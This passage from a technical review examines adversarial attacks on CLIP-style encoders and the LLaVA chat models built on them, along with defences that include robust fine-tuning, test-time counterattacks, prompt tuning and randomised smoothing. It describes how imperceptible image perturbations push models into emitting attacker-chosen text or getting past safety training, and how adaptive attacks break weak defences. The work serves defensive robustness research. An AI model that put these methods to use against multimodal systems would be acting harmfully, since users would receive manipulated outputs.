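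Charmer is too slow for training, so LEAF uses a simpler attack. It tries a space at each of 50 random places in the text, picks the place where the space does the most damage, then tries 50 random characters there. On a small CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 texts, compared with 118 seconds for the full Charmer attack. Robust accuracy was almost the same after training with either attack, at 59.8% and 60.2%.

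The main test used ViT-L/14, with images attacked at 2/255 and news articles attacked by changing one character. CLIP classifies an article by comparing it with one image for each topic.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
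| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the image encoder robust doesn't protect against altered text, or vice versa. Adding LEAF's robust text encoder to FARE's robust image encoder improves accuracy on attacked articles by almost 19 points. It also lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by about two points, because the text encoder embeds the class descriptions.

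The rule against new words mattered a great deal in training. Without it, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%. An encoder that learns to give "bear" and "beer" the same embedding loses distinctions it needs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of class descriptions had moved closer together.

The robust encoders also help on other text, but leave much room for improvement. When CLIP had to label short film reviews as positive or negative, changing one character cut the original model's accuracy to 6.8%. With both robust encoders, accuracy under this attack was 23.2%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some edits may have changed a review's meaning, because this test didn't apply the rule against new words. The rule did apply in a retrieval test on COCO, where the attacker could change two characters in each query. CLIP ranked the right picture first for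 30.7% of the altered queries with its original encoders and 40.2% with the robust ones. On unaltered queries, the scores were 49.1% and 48.7%, respectively.

In both studies, training with random edits produced much of the improvement. Training LEAF with one random edit per text, instead of a search, raised accuracy on attacked news articles from 44.5% to 54.4%, more than half of the full gain. When Waseda and colleagues replaced BERT-Attack with random word edits, accuracy under the joint attack fell only from 37.5% to 35.5%, and training took less than half the time. In 2014, random noise had given digit classifiers almost no protection. Waseda and colleagues suggest that text is different because simple edits cover most of what an attacker can do with one word.

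FARE and LEAF haven't been tested against a joint attack on images and text, the kind MAT was built to resist. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked images and text separately, and they acknowledge that a joint attack might still defeat FARE and LEAF together. That test is worth running because image-only defences had large losses under SGA.

### Image generators and chat models

Some generative models, such as the Stable Diffusion family of image generators, do use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put LEAF's encoders into two versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining the rest of either model. With the original encoder, changing two characters in a prompt describing a grizzly bear made one version draw a footballer. They scored each picture by its CLIP similarity to the unaltered prompt, multiplied by 100. For the larger version, SDXL, changing two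 characters lowered the average score from 31.9 to 24.7 with the original encoders and from 31.8 to 27.1 with LEAF's.

In chat models like LLaVA, the language model processes the user's question directly. These models don't use CLIP's text encoder, so making it robust can't protect them. Neither study tested a chat model with altered questions. The closest test by Waseda and colleagues had BLIP write captions, a task in which the only input is a picture. Under attack, BLIP's caption score was 77.8 with FARE, 74.4 with MAT and 83.6 with MAT+, so training on altered text gave no advantage by itself when only the picture could change.

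A chat model could in principle use MAT's image encoder, but that would again protect only against altered images. The language model would probably need training on altered questions to resist them, and Δ²LLaVA's adversarial instruction tuning didn't include any.

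## Can a model be defended without retraining its encoder?

Most of the defences described so far change an encoder's weights. A developer can instead leave the encoder unchanged and alter the prompt, the picture or the number of predictions used for each answer. These methods take little or no training and keep most of CLIP's clean accuracy. Many are more robust than TeCoA or FARE in published tests, but the attacks in those tests usually don't account for the defence.

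### Training the prompt

Adversarial prompt tuning replaces some of the words in CLIP's hand-written class descriptions with learned vectors. In *One Prompt Word Is Enough* (2024), Li, Guan and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained these vectors so that CLIP would match adversarial images with the right class. Even a single learned vector improved accuracy on adversarial images.

Write P for the learned vectors, φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder. The training solves

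$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(\phi(x'),\,\psi(y,P)\big)\Big].$$

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that only the prompt P is trained. Training needs labelled images from the task, and the user then applies the same trained prompt to every later image.

A text prompt can change the embeddings of the descriptions but not those of the pictures. If an attack gives a dog picture the same embedding as a typical cat picture, no choice of descriptions can separate the two. Some later methods therefore also add learned vectors, like the visual prompts that Mao and colleagues tried, to the image encoder's input.

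*Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces* (Wang, Ding and Mahanti, 2025) also alters the image. It smooths away fine detail while keeping edges, which disrupts the perturbation, and then uses the original CLIP's representations to guide the recovery of what the smoothing removed. The paper reports an excellent trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on four benchmarks. As with R-Adapt's blur, it matters whether the attacker computed gradients through the smoothing.

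*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines prompts trained in advance with adjustments for each image. A bank of prompts is first trained on adversarial ImageNet images. For each new image, a small network mixes these prompts, and the mixture is then adjusted using several random views of the image. The adjustment favours confident predictions and keeps the encoder's internal statistics close to values recorded earlier on clean and adversarial images. Across 11 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.1% for a ViT-B/16 and 49.1% for a ViT-B/32.

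TAME's threat model assumes the attacker has the model's weights but attacks before inference, when TAME hasn't yet adapted its prompts to the picture. The results therefore probably don't cover an attacker who anticipates the adaptation. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that an earlier prompt-tuning method from 2024 assumed the attacker had the model but not the user's prompts, even though those prompts were fixed.

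### Counterattacking the picture

Xing and colleagues proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC), which need no training at all. They had noticed that small random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial picture less than that of a clean one. They call this "false stability" and use it to decide which pictures to change:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value, and measure how far the embedding moves as a fraction of its length.
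2. If this fraction, τ, is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. If τ is below 0.2, use a few PGD steps to push the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it started, within 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving the later ones more weight, then add the result to the picture and classify it.

In symbols, τ and the counterattack δ are

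$$\tau=\frac{\lVert\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2},\qquad \delta^*(x)=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2,$$

where n is the random noise. For example, if an embedding has length 10 and noise moves it by 1.2, τ is 0.12 and the counterattack goes ahead. If noise moves it by 2.5, τ is 0.25 and the defence does nothing more. With two steps, the weights are about 2% for the starting noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second.

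The search in step 3 is the untargeted attack on the embedding, run by the defender. It needs no label, but the defender also doesn't know where the correct embedding lies. The defender hopes that moving away from a wrong embedding will often lead back to a correct one.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 1/255 |
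|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Combining nine crops and flips | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |

At 4/255, TTC kept 20.6% accuracy with five counterattack steps instead of two. The extra steps also reduced accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNet, it was 59.7% without a defence, 49.4% with two steps and 34.0% with five.

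TTC looks much better than adversarial fine-tuning in the table, but the attacker knew less about it. The attacker had the weights of every model but didn't know what the user does to the image at test time. TeCoA and FARE defend only through their weights, so the attacker knew their whole defence, whereas the attacks on TTC were designed to fool plain CLIP, without knowledge of the counterattack. The fine-tuned encoders were also weak examples of adversarial fine-tuning, trained on TinyImageNet with two-step attacks.

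Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated test-time defences for ordinary classifiers, and they describe one for TTC. The attacker includes the counterattack in the loss:

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(\phi(x'+\delta^*(x')),\,y\big).$$

The attacker replaces the full counterattack with a single step to make the gradient easy to compute. Xing and colleagues write that this attack may break TTC but report no results for it.

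An attacker could also exploit the threshold. When Xing and colleagues lowered it from 0.2 to 0.05, the counterattack seldom started, and accuracy under attack fell from 39.2% to 4.6%. An attacker who knows the rule could search for a misclassified picture with a τ above 0.2. TTC would then only add noise, which gave 3.9% accuracy by itself. How often such pictures exist is unknown.

In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced TTC's result, measuring 21.2% accuracy at 4/255 compared with the original 20.6%. They also introduced DOC, a variant that adds random directions and momentum to the counterattack, and measured 31.0% accuracy under the same attack and 58.3% on clean images. Their AutoAttack results are harder to interpret because they report 17.1% for DOC in one comparison and 25.9% in another. Their main experiments don't include an attack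 designed for either defence. As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have published one for TTC.

### How an uninformed attack misleads

A defence can do well against adversarial images computed on the undefended model because it moves them to a point the attacker never tested. Suppose an image can move along one direction, measured in steps of 1/255. The model misclassifies it only between 3 and 6 steps, and the loss is highest at 4.5, so an attacker who maximises the loss on the undefended model chooses 4.5. The defence moves every incoming image 2.5 steps further before classifying it, which puts the attacked image at 7 steps, where the model classifies it correctly.

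The defence moves a clean picture from 0 to 2.5, where the model still classifies it correctly. An attacker who may change the picture by up to 4 steps and knows only the undefended model chooses 4, as close as possible to the peak. The defence moves this picture to 6.5, where the model is also correct, so the measured robustness is perfect. An attacker who knows about the defence instead submits the picture at 1, using only a quarter of the allowed change. The undefended model would classify this picture correctly, but the defence moves it to 3.5, where the model gets it wrong.

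Two checks can reveal the problem in published results. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave a picture unchanged. It also can't rise as the attack radius grows, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Both rules hold for a fixed defence tested on the same pictures, apart from small differences caused by randomness.

*ATAC* (2025), which corrects a picture's embedding using altered copies of the picture, fails the first check. Its robust accuracy sometimes exceeds its clean accuracy, which the paper presents as a strength.

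*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compares several defences at four radii, which makes the second check possible. The table shows its results on Caltech101, a collection of pictures of common objects. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) introduced MAC, which guides the counterattack with several views of the picture.

| Radius | TTC | MAC | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.1% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
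| 1/255 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 81.8% |
| 4/255 | 45.7% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| 8/255 | 19.1% | 55.3% | 84.4% |
| 16/255 | 4.4% | 25.9% | 85.5% |

MAC's accuracy rises by 25 points between 1/255 and 4/255. If its settings were the same at both radii, its true accuracy at 4/255 is at most 50.9%, because an attacker could reuse the successful images from 1/255. ReACT-CLIP is as accurate at 16/255 as on clean images, although a change of that size is often visible. Most likely, the attack targeted plain CLIP, and a larger radius only fitted the images more closely to a model that the defence alters.

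TTC's results fall as the radius grows, as expected, and at 16/255 even an attack that ignores the counterattack defeats TTC. This decline doesn't show that TTC would resist an attacker who knows about the counterattack.

Very simple defences also do suspiciously well in such tests. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares defences on ImageNet and reports 43.2% accuracy under attack for one labelled LPF, presumably a low-pass filter that blurs the image, and 35.8% for TTC. The filter's accuracy would probably have been much lower if the attack had accounted for the blur.

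### Adapting the prompt to each picture

Test-time prompt tuning starts with many altered copies of a picture, called views, made by random cropping, resizing and flipping. A perturbation's effect depends on the exact position of each pixel, so the model may still classify some views correctly. The basic method, TPT, selects the views with the most confident predictions, averages those predictions, and changes the prompt to make the average more confident. Under attack, this can reinforce a wrong answer, because confident predictions can be wrong.

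Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, compare the whole set of views with several prompts for each class. Their method, RITA, uses 64 views and four learned prompts per class. It measures the fit by optimal transport, which finds the lowest total cost of matching one set of points to another. If v₁ to v_N are the views' embeddings and t₁ to t_M are those of a class's prompts, the distance to that class is

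$$d=\min_{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}T_{nm}\big(1-\cos(v_n,t_m)\big).$$

T specifies how much of each view to match to each prompt. Every view contributes a total weight of 1/N, and every prompt receives 1/M. RITA adds a smoothing term that speeds up the calculation.

With two views and two prompts, the first view might have costs of 0.70 and 0.76, and the second 0.78 and 0.72. The best plan matches the first view to the first prompt and the second view to the second prompt, for a cost of (0.70 + 0.72)/2, or 0.71. Averaging over all four pairs would give 0.74. A class can therefore fit well even if different views match different prompts.

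RITA takes one gradient step on the prompts for each picture. It also stores the embeddings of confident views from earlier pictures, sorted by predicted class, and adds a second transport distance, measured to these stored examples. It then predicts the class with the lowest total distance.

The table shows averages over eight datasets for a ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues give the radii as 1.0 and 4.0, presumably in units of 1/255. R-TPT is an earlier prompt-tuning defence from 2025.

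| Method | Time per picture | Clean accuracy | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | Not given | 53.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Averaging the views' predictions | Not given | 61.1% | 51.6% | 33.8% |
| TPT | 1.52 s | 61.7% | 39.3% | 21.9% |
| R-TPT | 1.70 s | 61.1% | 50.5% | 33.1% |
| RITA | 1.76 s | 62.0% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

Almost all of RITA's apparent robustness comes from using many views. Averaging their predictions, with no change to the prompts, gives 51.6% at the smaller radius, and the rest of RITA adds 1.1 points. The added computing time can't be calculated exactly without a time for plain CLIP, but RITA encodes 64 views of each picture instead of one. It takes 1.76 seconds per picture, so 50,000 pictures would take about a day.

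Zhu and colleagues computed the adversarial images on the original CLIP, which they call a realistic threat model. They also ran an attack they call adaptive, in which the attacker knows how RITA makes its views. The results below are for the smaller radius, with the most damaging attack on RITA first. DI is a form of PGD that randomly transforms the picture at each step so that the adversarial image transfers better to other models.

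| Attack | Plain CLIP | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 4.9% | 44.2% | 46.2% |
| FGSM | 1.4% | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD | 1.8% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| "Adaptive" attack | 6.1% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| AutoAttack | 3.2% | 52.6% | 55.4% |

The attacks rank in nearly the reverse of the order a sound test should give. FGSM, the one-step attack from 2014, did more damage to RITA than AutoAttack did. The adaptive attack left RITA with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary PGD did, even though an attacker with more knowledge could always use the PGD images instead. DI, whose images have to survive random transformations, was the most effective.

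A stronger adaptive attack would average its gradients over many random views and backpropagate through the transport calculation and the prompt update. R-TPT and RITA might keep some robustness against it, since one perturbation has to work on many crops at once. But no one seems to have independently tested RITA this way either, so its 52.7% is mainly evidence that random cropping often defeats images made to fool plain CLIP.

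### A proof in place of a test

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change to the picture within a certain radius, which depends on how much more common the answer is than the others. The guarantee holds for every attack within that radius, even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence.

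The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius, measured as Euclidean distance, is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive for higher probabilities and negative for lower ones.

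The formula follows from how much a small shift can change the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the original distribution. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by r/σ. The runner-up can tie with the top class only when these two values are equal, which happens at r = R.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

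$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}(1.28+1.28)\approx0.32.$$

At that distance, r/σ is also 1.28, and both probabilities could reach 50%. At any shorter distance, the original answer must still win.

This radius is small by the standards of the other tests. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.52. A certified radius of 0.32 covers a uniform change of only about 0.2/255 per value, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. It also covers larger changes to individual values if they are confined to a few pixels.

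Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from repeated predictions. If all n noisy copies get the same class and the defender wants to be 99.9% sure of the certificate, the highest lower bound they can claim for p_A is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25 and p_B set to 1 − p_A, the largest certificates are as follows.

| Predictions per picture | Lower limit for p_A | Largest certified radius |
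|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Certifying a radius of 1.52 at σ = 0.25 would take about 12 billion predictions, even if they all agreed. Noise at this level already changes each colour value by typically 64 steps. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes the picture harder for CLIP to recognise, which usually lowers p_A and clean accuracy.

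In CLIP, the image embeddings of the noisy copies don't depend on the class descriptions, so a user can store them and compare them with a new list of classes without running the image encoder again. In 2023, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues presented Open Vocabulary Certification, which also reuses earlier results, and reported that it certifies CLIP for new descriptions about a hundred times faster. A new image still needs its own set of noisy predictions, and the proof covers only the choice among listed classes, not the text that a chat model writes.

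## Do the gains hold under stronger attacks, other perturbations and newer models?

Unlike randomised smoothing, adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, so researchers have to measure its robustness with attacks. Most of these tests limit the perturbation in the same way as the training did, and to a similar radius, but attackers can use other kinds of perturbation or larger ones.

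### Larger changes

When Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 4/255, no LLaVA with a robust encoder produced the attacker's text. They repeated the attack at 8/255 and 16/255, again with six target texts, ten images per text and 5,000 steps. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and the average caption score (CIDEr) of the model's answers. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were trained on changes of up to 4/255, and ΔCLIP on changes of up to 8/255.

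| LLaVA's encoder and tuning | Success, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Success, 16/255 | Captions, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA | 0% | 54.5 | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| FARE | 1.7% | 57.9 | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 1.7% | 103.5 | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 0% | 91.3 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 0% | 94.5 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

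In this test, FARE resisted almost every attack at twice its training radius but failed on most images at four times that radius. Adversarial pre-training on web data didn't prevent this, as the ΔCLIP model with ordinary instruction tuning still produced the target on 33 of the 60 images at 16/255. FARE produced it on 39, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adversarial instruction tuning helped much more, and the model tuned at 8/255 produced the target on only two images.

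Both of those images had the same target, a false caption about side effects after vaccination. With 60 images in total, the true success rate against this model could be from about 0.4% to 12%. Results for a single target text are even less precise, because each image counts for ten percentage points.

The changes also become visible at 16/255. Wang and colleagues found that artefacts were easier to see as the radius grew, and were more noticeable in images made against adversarially tuned models than in those made against the original CLIP. Parts of the target sentence appeared as writing in the images made against the tuned models. There was a hint of the same effect at 8/255. When the target began with "Sell your stocks", LLaVA with FARE described a picture of a parked motorcycle as showing a "Sellwood sign" by the road.

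Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 scaling study, some of the attacked images that fooled the best network also fooled people. A model's mistake in repeating the attacker's words is more understandable if a person can also read them in the picture than if they are hidden in faint noise. An unsuspecting user would also be more likely to notice the attack. The results at 16/255 are useful for comparing models, but they exaggerate the danger of a hidden attack.

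### What attack success leaves out

Wang and colleagues reported caption scores alongside attack success rates, because a model that gave every image the same caption would resist every targeted attack but be useless. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on one image in 60 both for FARE and for ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning, but the ΔCLIP model's captions scored 103.5 and FARE's scored 57.9.

An attack that fails to produce the attacker's text can still make a model's captions much worse. At 16/255, the ΔCLIP model with ordinary tuning never printed the command to send an email, yet its caption score in that test was 41.7, down from 119.4 at 4/255. The most heavily trained model nearly always avoided the attacker's text at 16/255, but its average caption score was about a third of its score at 4/255.

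Attacks at 16/255 have a surprisingly low success rate against TeCoA, given that it did worse than FARE on most other tests in LLaVA. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to answer without using the picture. This is consistent with its captions, which were the worst of all the robust models at 4/255. But TeCoA also held up better than FARE beyond the training radius in zero-shot classification, which uses no language model, so some of its resistance is probably real.

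### More effort from the attacker

Whether a model looks safe can depend on the number of attack steps. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with the original CLIP at 2/255, using 25 images for each of six target texts. The attack succeeded on 89 of the 150 images (59.3%) after 500 steps and on all of them after 10,000. Results at 500 steps varied by target text, with the attack producing an insult for all 25 images but the email command for only seven. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough for every image.

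Too few steps may also explain why the attack succeeded only 1.7% of the time on FARE at 8/255. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps instead of 5,000, and their targeted attacks on FARE at that size largely succeeded. Their attacks may also have been easier because their version of FARE took images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which gives an attacker 2.25 times as many values to change, and because one of their three target texts, "Please Reset Your Password", was short. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder adversarially pre-trained on web data, resisted the same attack.

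Untargeted attacks on question answering can also be too weak because people often give different answers to the same question, and the standard scoring accepts several of them. If an attack makes only one answer unlikely, the model can still give another. The stronger sequence of attacks from Schlarmann and colleagues attacks each of the five most common answers in turn, then tries to force an answer that is nearly always wrong, such as "Maybe" or "Word".

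Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of attack at 8/255. On VQAv2, LLaVA with the original CLIP had 26.3% accuracy under the single attack and 0% under the stronger sequence. Two robust encoders, FARE and AdvXL-H, both averaged about 26% over four sets of questions under the single attack, but under the sequence FARE fell to 14.2% and AdvXL-H only to 21.3%. On captions, the sequence cut FARE's average score by two-thirds, from 39.0 to 13.0, and AdvXLCLIP-L's by about a third, from 64.1 to 41.6.

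Gains can also be larger under a stronger attack. Adversarial instruction tuning improved AdvXLCLIP-L's accuracy on questions by 1.5 points under the single attack and by 4.3 points under the sequence.

Most of the gains from changing the prompt as a defence disappeared under the sequence. In 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested prompt changes with the single attack and reported that a different prompt, such as one that warns of possible tampering, could make an undefended chat model more robust. Malik and colleagues used the sequence to test four such changes, including random strings placed before the prompt, and found only marginal gains for the undefended model.

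The number of attack steps mattered less in training. Malik and colleagues tuned AdvXLCLIP-L's LLaVA with one, three or five steps and tested each version with the sequence. The caption scores were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, and question-answering accuracy was 27.3%, 30.2% and 29.8%. One-step training had failed badly on ImageNet classifiers in 2016, but here the image encoder was already robust and stayed frozen.

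Robust encoders also make LLaVA less likely to write harmful text when an attacker alters an image to bypass the model's safety training. Schlarmann and colleagues call their test of this preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

### Attack images made on robust encoders

Adversarial images made using the original CLIP hardly affect FARE or TeCoA, but an attacker can also download a robust encoder and use it to make the images. Malik and colleagues tested this with four versions of LLaVA. With perturbations of up to 8/255, images made using FARE lowered the COCO caption score of the LLaVA version that uses the original CLIP to 44.9.

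Images made to attack AdvXL-H had much less effect on the original CLIP, which still scored 111.8. FARE's training, unlike AdvXL-H's, keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's, so a change that misleads FARE probably misleads CLIP in a similar way.

Attacks also transferred fairly weakly between unrelated robust encoders. FARE scored 96.6 on adversarial images made using AdvXL-H and 19.1 on those made using FARE itself. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which encoder a system uses, even when all the candidates are public.

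In a test at 16/255, Malik and colleagues assumed the attacker did not have the robust models' weights. They altered 100 images using five ordinary encoders at once, including SigLIP, a newer alternative to CLIP, and asked GPT-4 whether each model's description correctly identified the main object. AdvXLCLIP-L and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H were 10 to 12 points more accurate than the nearest robust alternative. With only 100 images, a gap of that size is suggestive but not conclusive.

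### Patches and other kinds of change

The encoders described so far were trained against changes limited by the max norm, which lets every pixel value change a little. An attacker might instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, which allows a few values to change a lot. Changing every value by 2/255 gives the same Euclidean length as changing 1% of the values by 20/255, but training at 2/255 doesn't include the second kind of change. An adversarial patch goes further by covering one part of the picture with any colours the attacker chooses.

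*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes tests of all three kinds on FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255. The attack uses a pool of public CLIP-type encoders as surrogates to compute one change that works on many images. It doesn't use the weights of the encoder under attack. The table gives average success rates over eight classification datasets, where success means any wrong label. The figures for ordinary encoders are averages over nine encoders, with a pool of 16 surrogates for the max norm and 64 for the other two.

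| Limit on the change | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 69.2% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Euclidean length | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The rows can't be compared directly, because there is no common scale for the size of a patch and the size of a faint change, but results within a row can be. Adversarial training helped greatly against the kind of change used in training and partly against the Euclidean kind, but it gave no protection against the patch. The tests are also lenient, because an attacker who had the encoder's weights and made a separate change for each image could do at least as well.

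TeCoA again did better than FARE on perturbations it wasn't trained on, by a wide margin for Euclidean perturbations. This may be because TeCoA only requires the right description to score higher than the others, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The obvious remedy is to train against several kinds of change together. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of changes that the three limits allow, the objective becomes

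$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\,\in\,S_1\cup S_2\cup S_3} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Running a separate attack for each set would roughly triple the computation spent on attacks. Researchers have trained classifiers this way, but according to *X-Transfer Attacks*, nobody had explored it for CLIP by 2025.

### Written words in the picture

CLIP learned from captioned images, so it also learned to read. In a typographic attack, someone adds words to a picture, such as a label reading "cat" next to a dog, and CLIP classifies the picture by those words. The attack needs no gradients, and black letters on a white label change pixels by far more than any radius used in adversarial training.

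Researchers have built separate defences for this attack. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three earlier ones. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on artificial examples of the attack, then interpolates between the new and original weights. Defense-Prefix leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name.

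Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) present a defence that needs no training in *Dyslexify*. They located attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder that detect written words and pass that information to the summary vector. Switching off a selected group of these heads improved performance by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added words, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%. The defence may help chat models less, because LLaVA uses the patch vectors rather than the summary vector.

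The response of adversarially trained encoders to written words is harder to predict. With FARE, LLaVA correctly answers far fewer questions about text in pictures, so misleading words might affect it less, but only because it reads badly. ΔCLIP reads almost as well as the original CLIP and probably remains vulnerable to misleading words. The images made at 16/255 contain visible writing, which also suggests that words can still sway robust models. Wang and colleagues proposed training on pictures with misleading words as a next step.

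### Unusual but unaltered pictures

Unaltered photographs can also differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues tested clean accuracy on several variants of ImageNet, using TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255.

| Test images | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 69.8% | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.7% |
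| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 87.8% | 74.4% | 80.2% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier classifier) | 70.8% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 46.1% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered accuracy only moderately on drawings, but on ImageNet-A it lowered accuracy by 47 points for FARE and 51 for TeCoA. Both encoders started from the original CLIP in the table, so fine-tuning must have caused the loss. ΔCLIP is harder to judge because it has different training data. Its accuracy of 46.1% is close to OpenCLIP's 46.5%, although ΔCLIP is larger. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data seem to suit ImageNet-A unusually well.

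A system with a fine-tuned robust encoder could therefore make many more mistakes on odd photographs in everyday use, where most pictures aren't adversarial. These datasets don't measure resistance to blur, fog or other image damage. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder lost little performance when they added random noise to clean pictures, so a robust encoder has little room to improve on it there.

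### Newer encoders and chat models

The robust chat models described so far are versions of LLaVA-1.5 or OpenFlamingo, both from 2023. Malik and colleagues found that AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed FARE in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. For OpenFlamingo, however, they report only averages of clean and attacked scores, so the gain in robustness alone is unclear. Wang and colleagues left other designs to future research.

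Other encoders besides OpenAI's CLIP are vulnerable too. In the *X-Transfer Attacks* experiments, attacks succeeded 69.2% of the time on average across nine ordinary encoders, and the attacker didn't need access to any of them. Robust training also works without OpenAI's image encoder, as ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L show. Like CLIP, though, both learned by matching images with text, so the results don't show whether the same gains are possible for encoders that learn differently.

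Some newer chat models train the image encoder together with the language model. The resulting encoder differs from any public CLIP, so a robust CLIP can't simply replace it. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the finished system's own encoder, which would take little extra computation, but they tested only systems with frozen encoders.

Other new designs combine several image encoders to capture finer detail. Malik and colleagues tried pairs of encoders in LLaVA and found that the weaker encoder limited the robustness of the whole model. Adding the original CLIP to the robust encoder AdvXL-G raised the F1 score on the POPE hallucination test from 82.4 to 86.3, almost exactly the score of CLIP alone. But it also made the model easier to attack, so a developer who adds an ordinary encoder for accuracy may lose much of the robust one's protection.

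Outsiders can't tell from attacking a commercial model whether its developer uses adversarial training. The attacks of August 2026 used a radius of 16/255, at which several robust versions of LLaVA also fail often when the attacker has their weights. A better test would measure accuracy at 2/255 or 4/255 with access to the encoder's weights, but only the developer or testers it chooses can run it.
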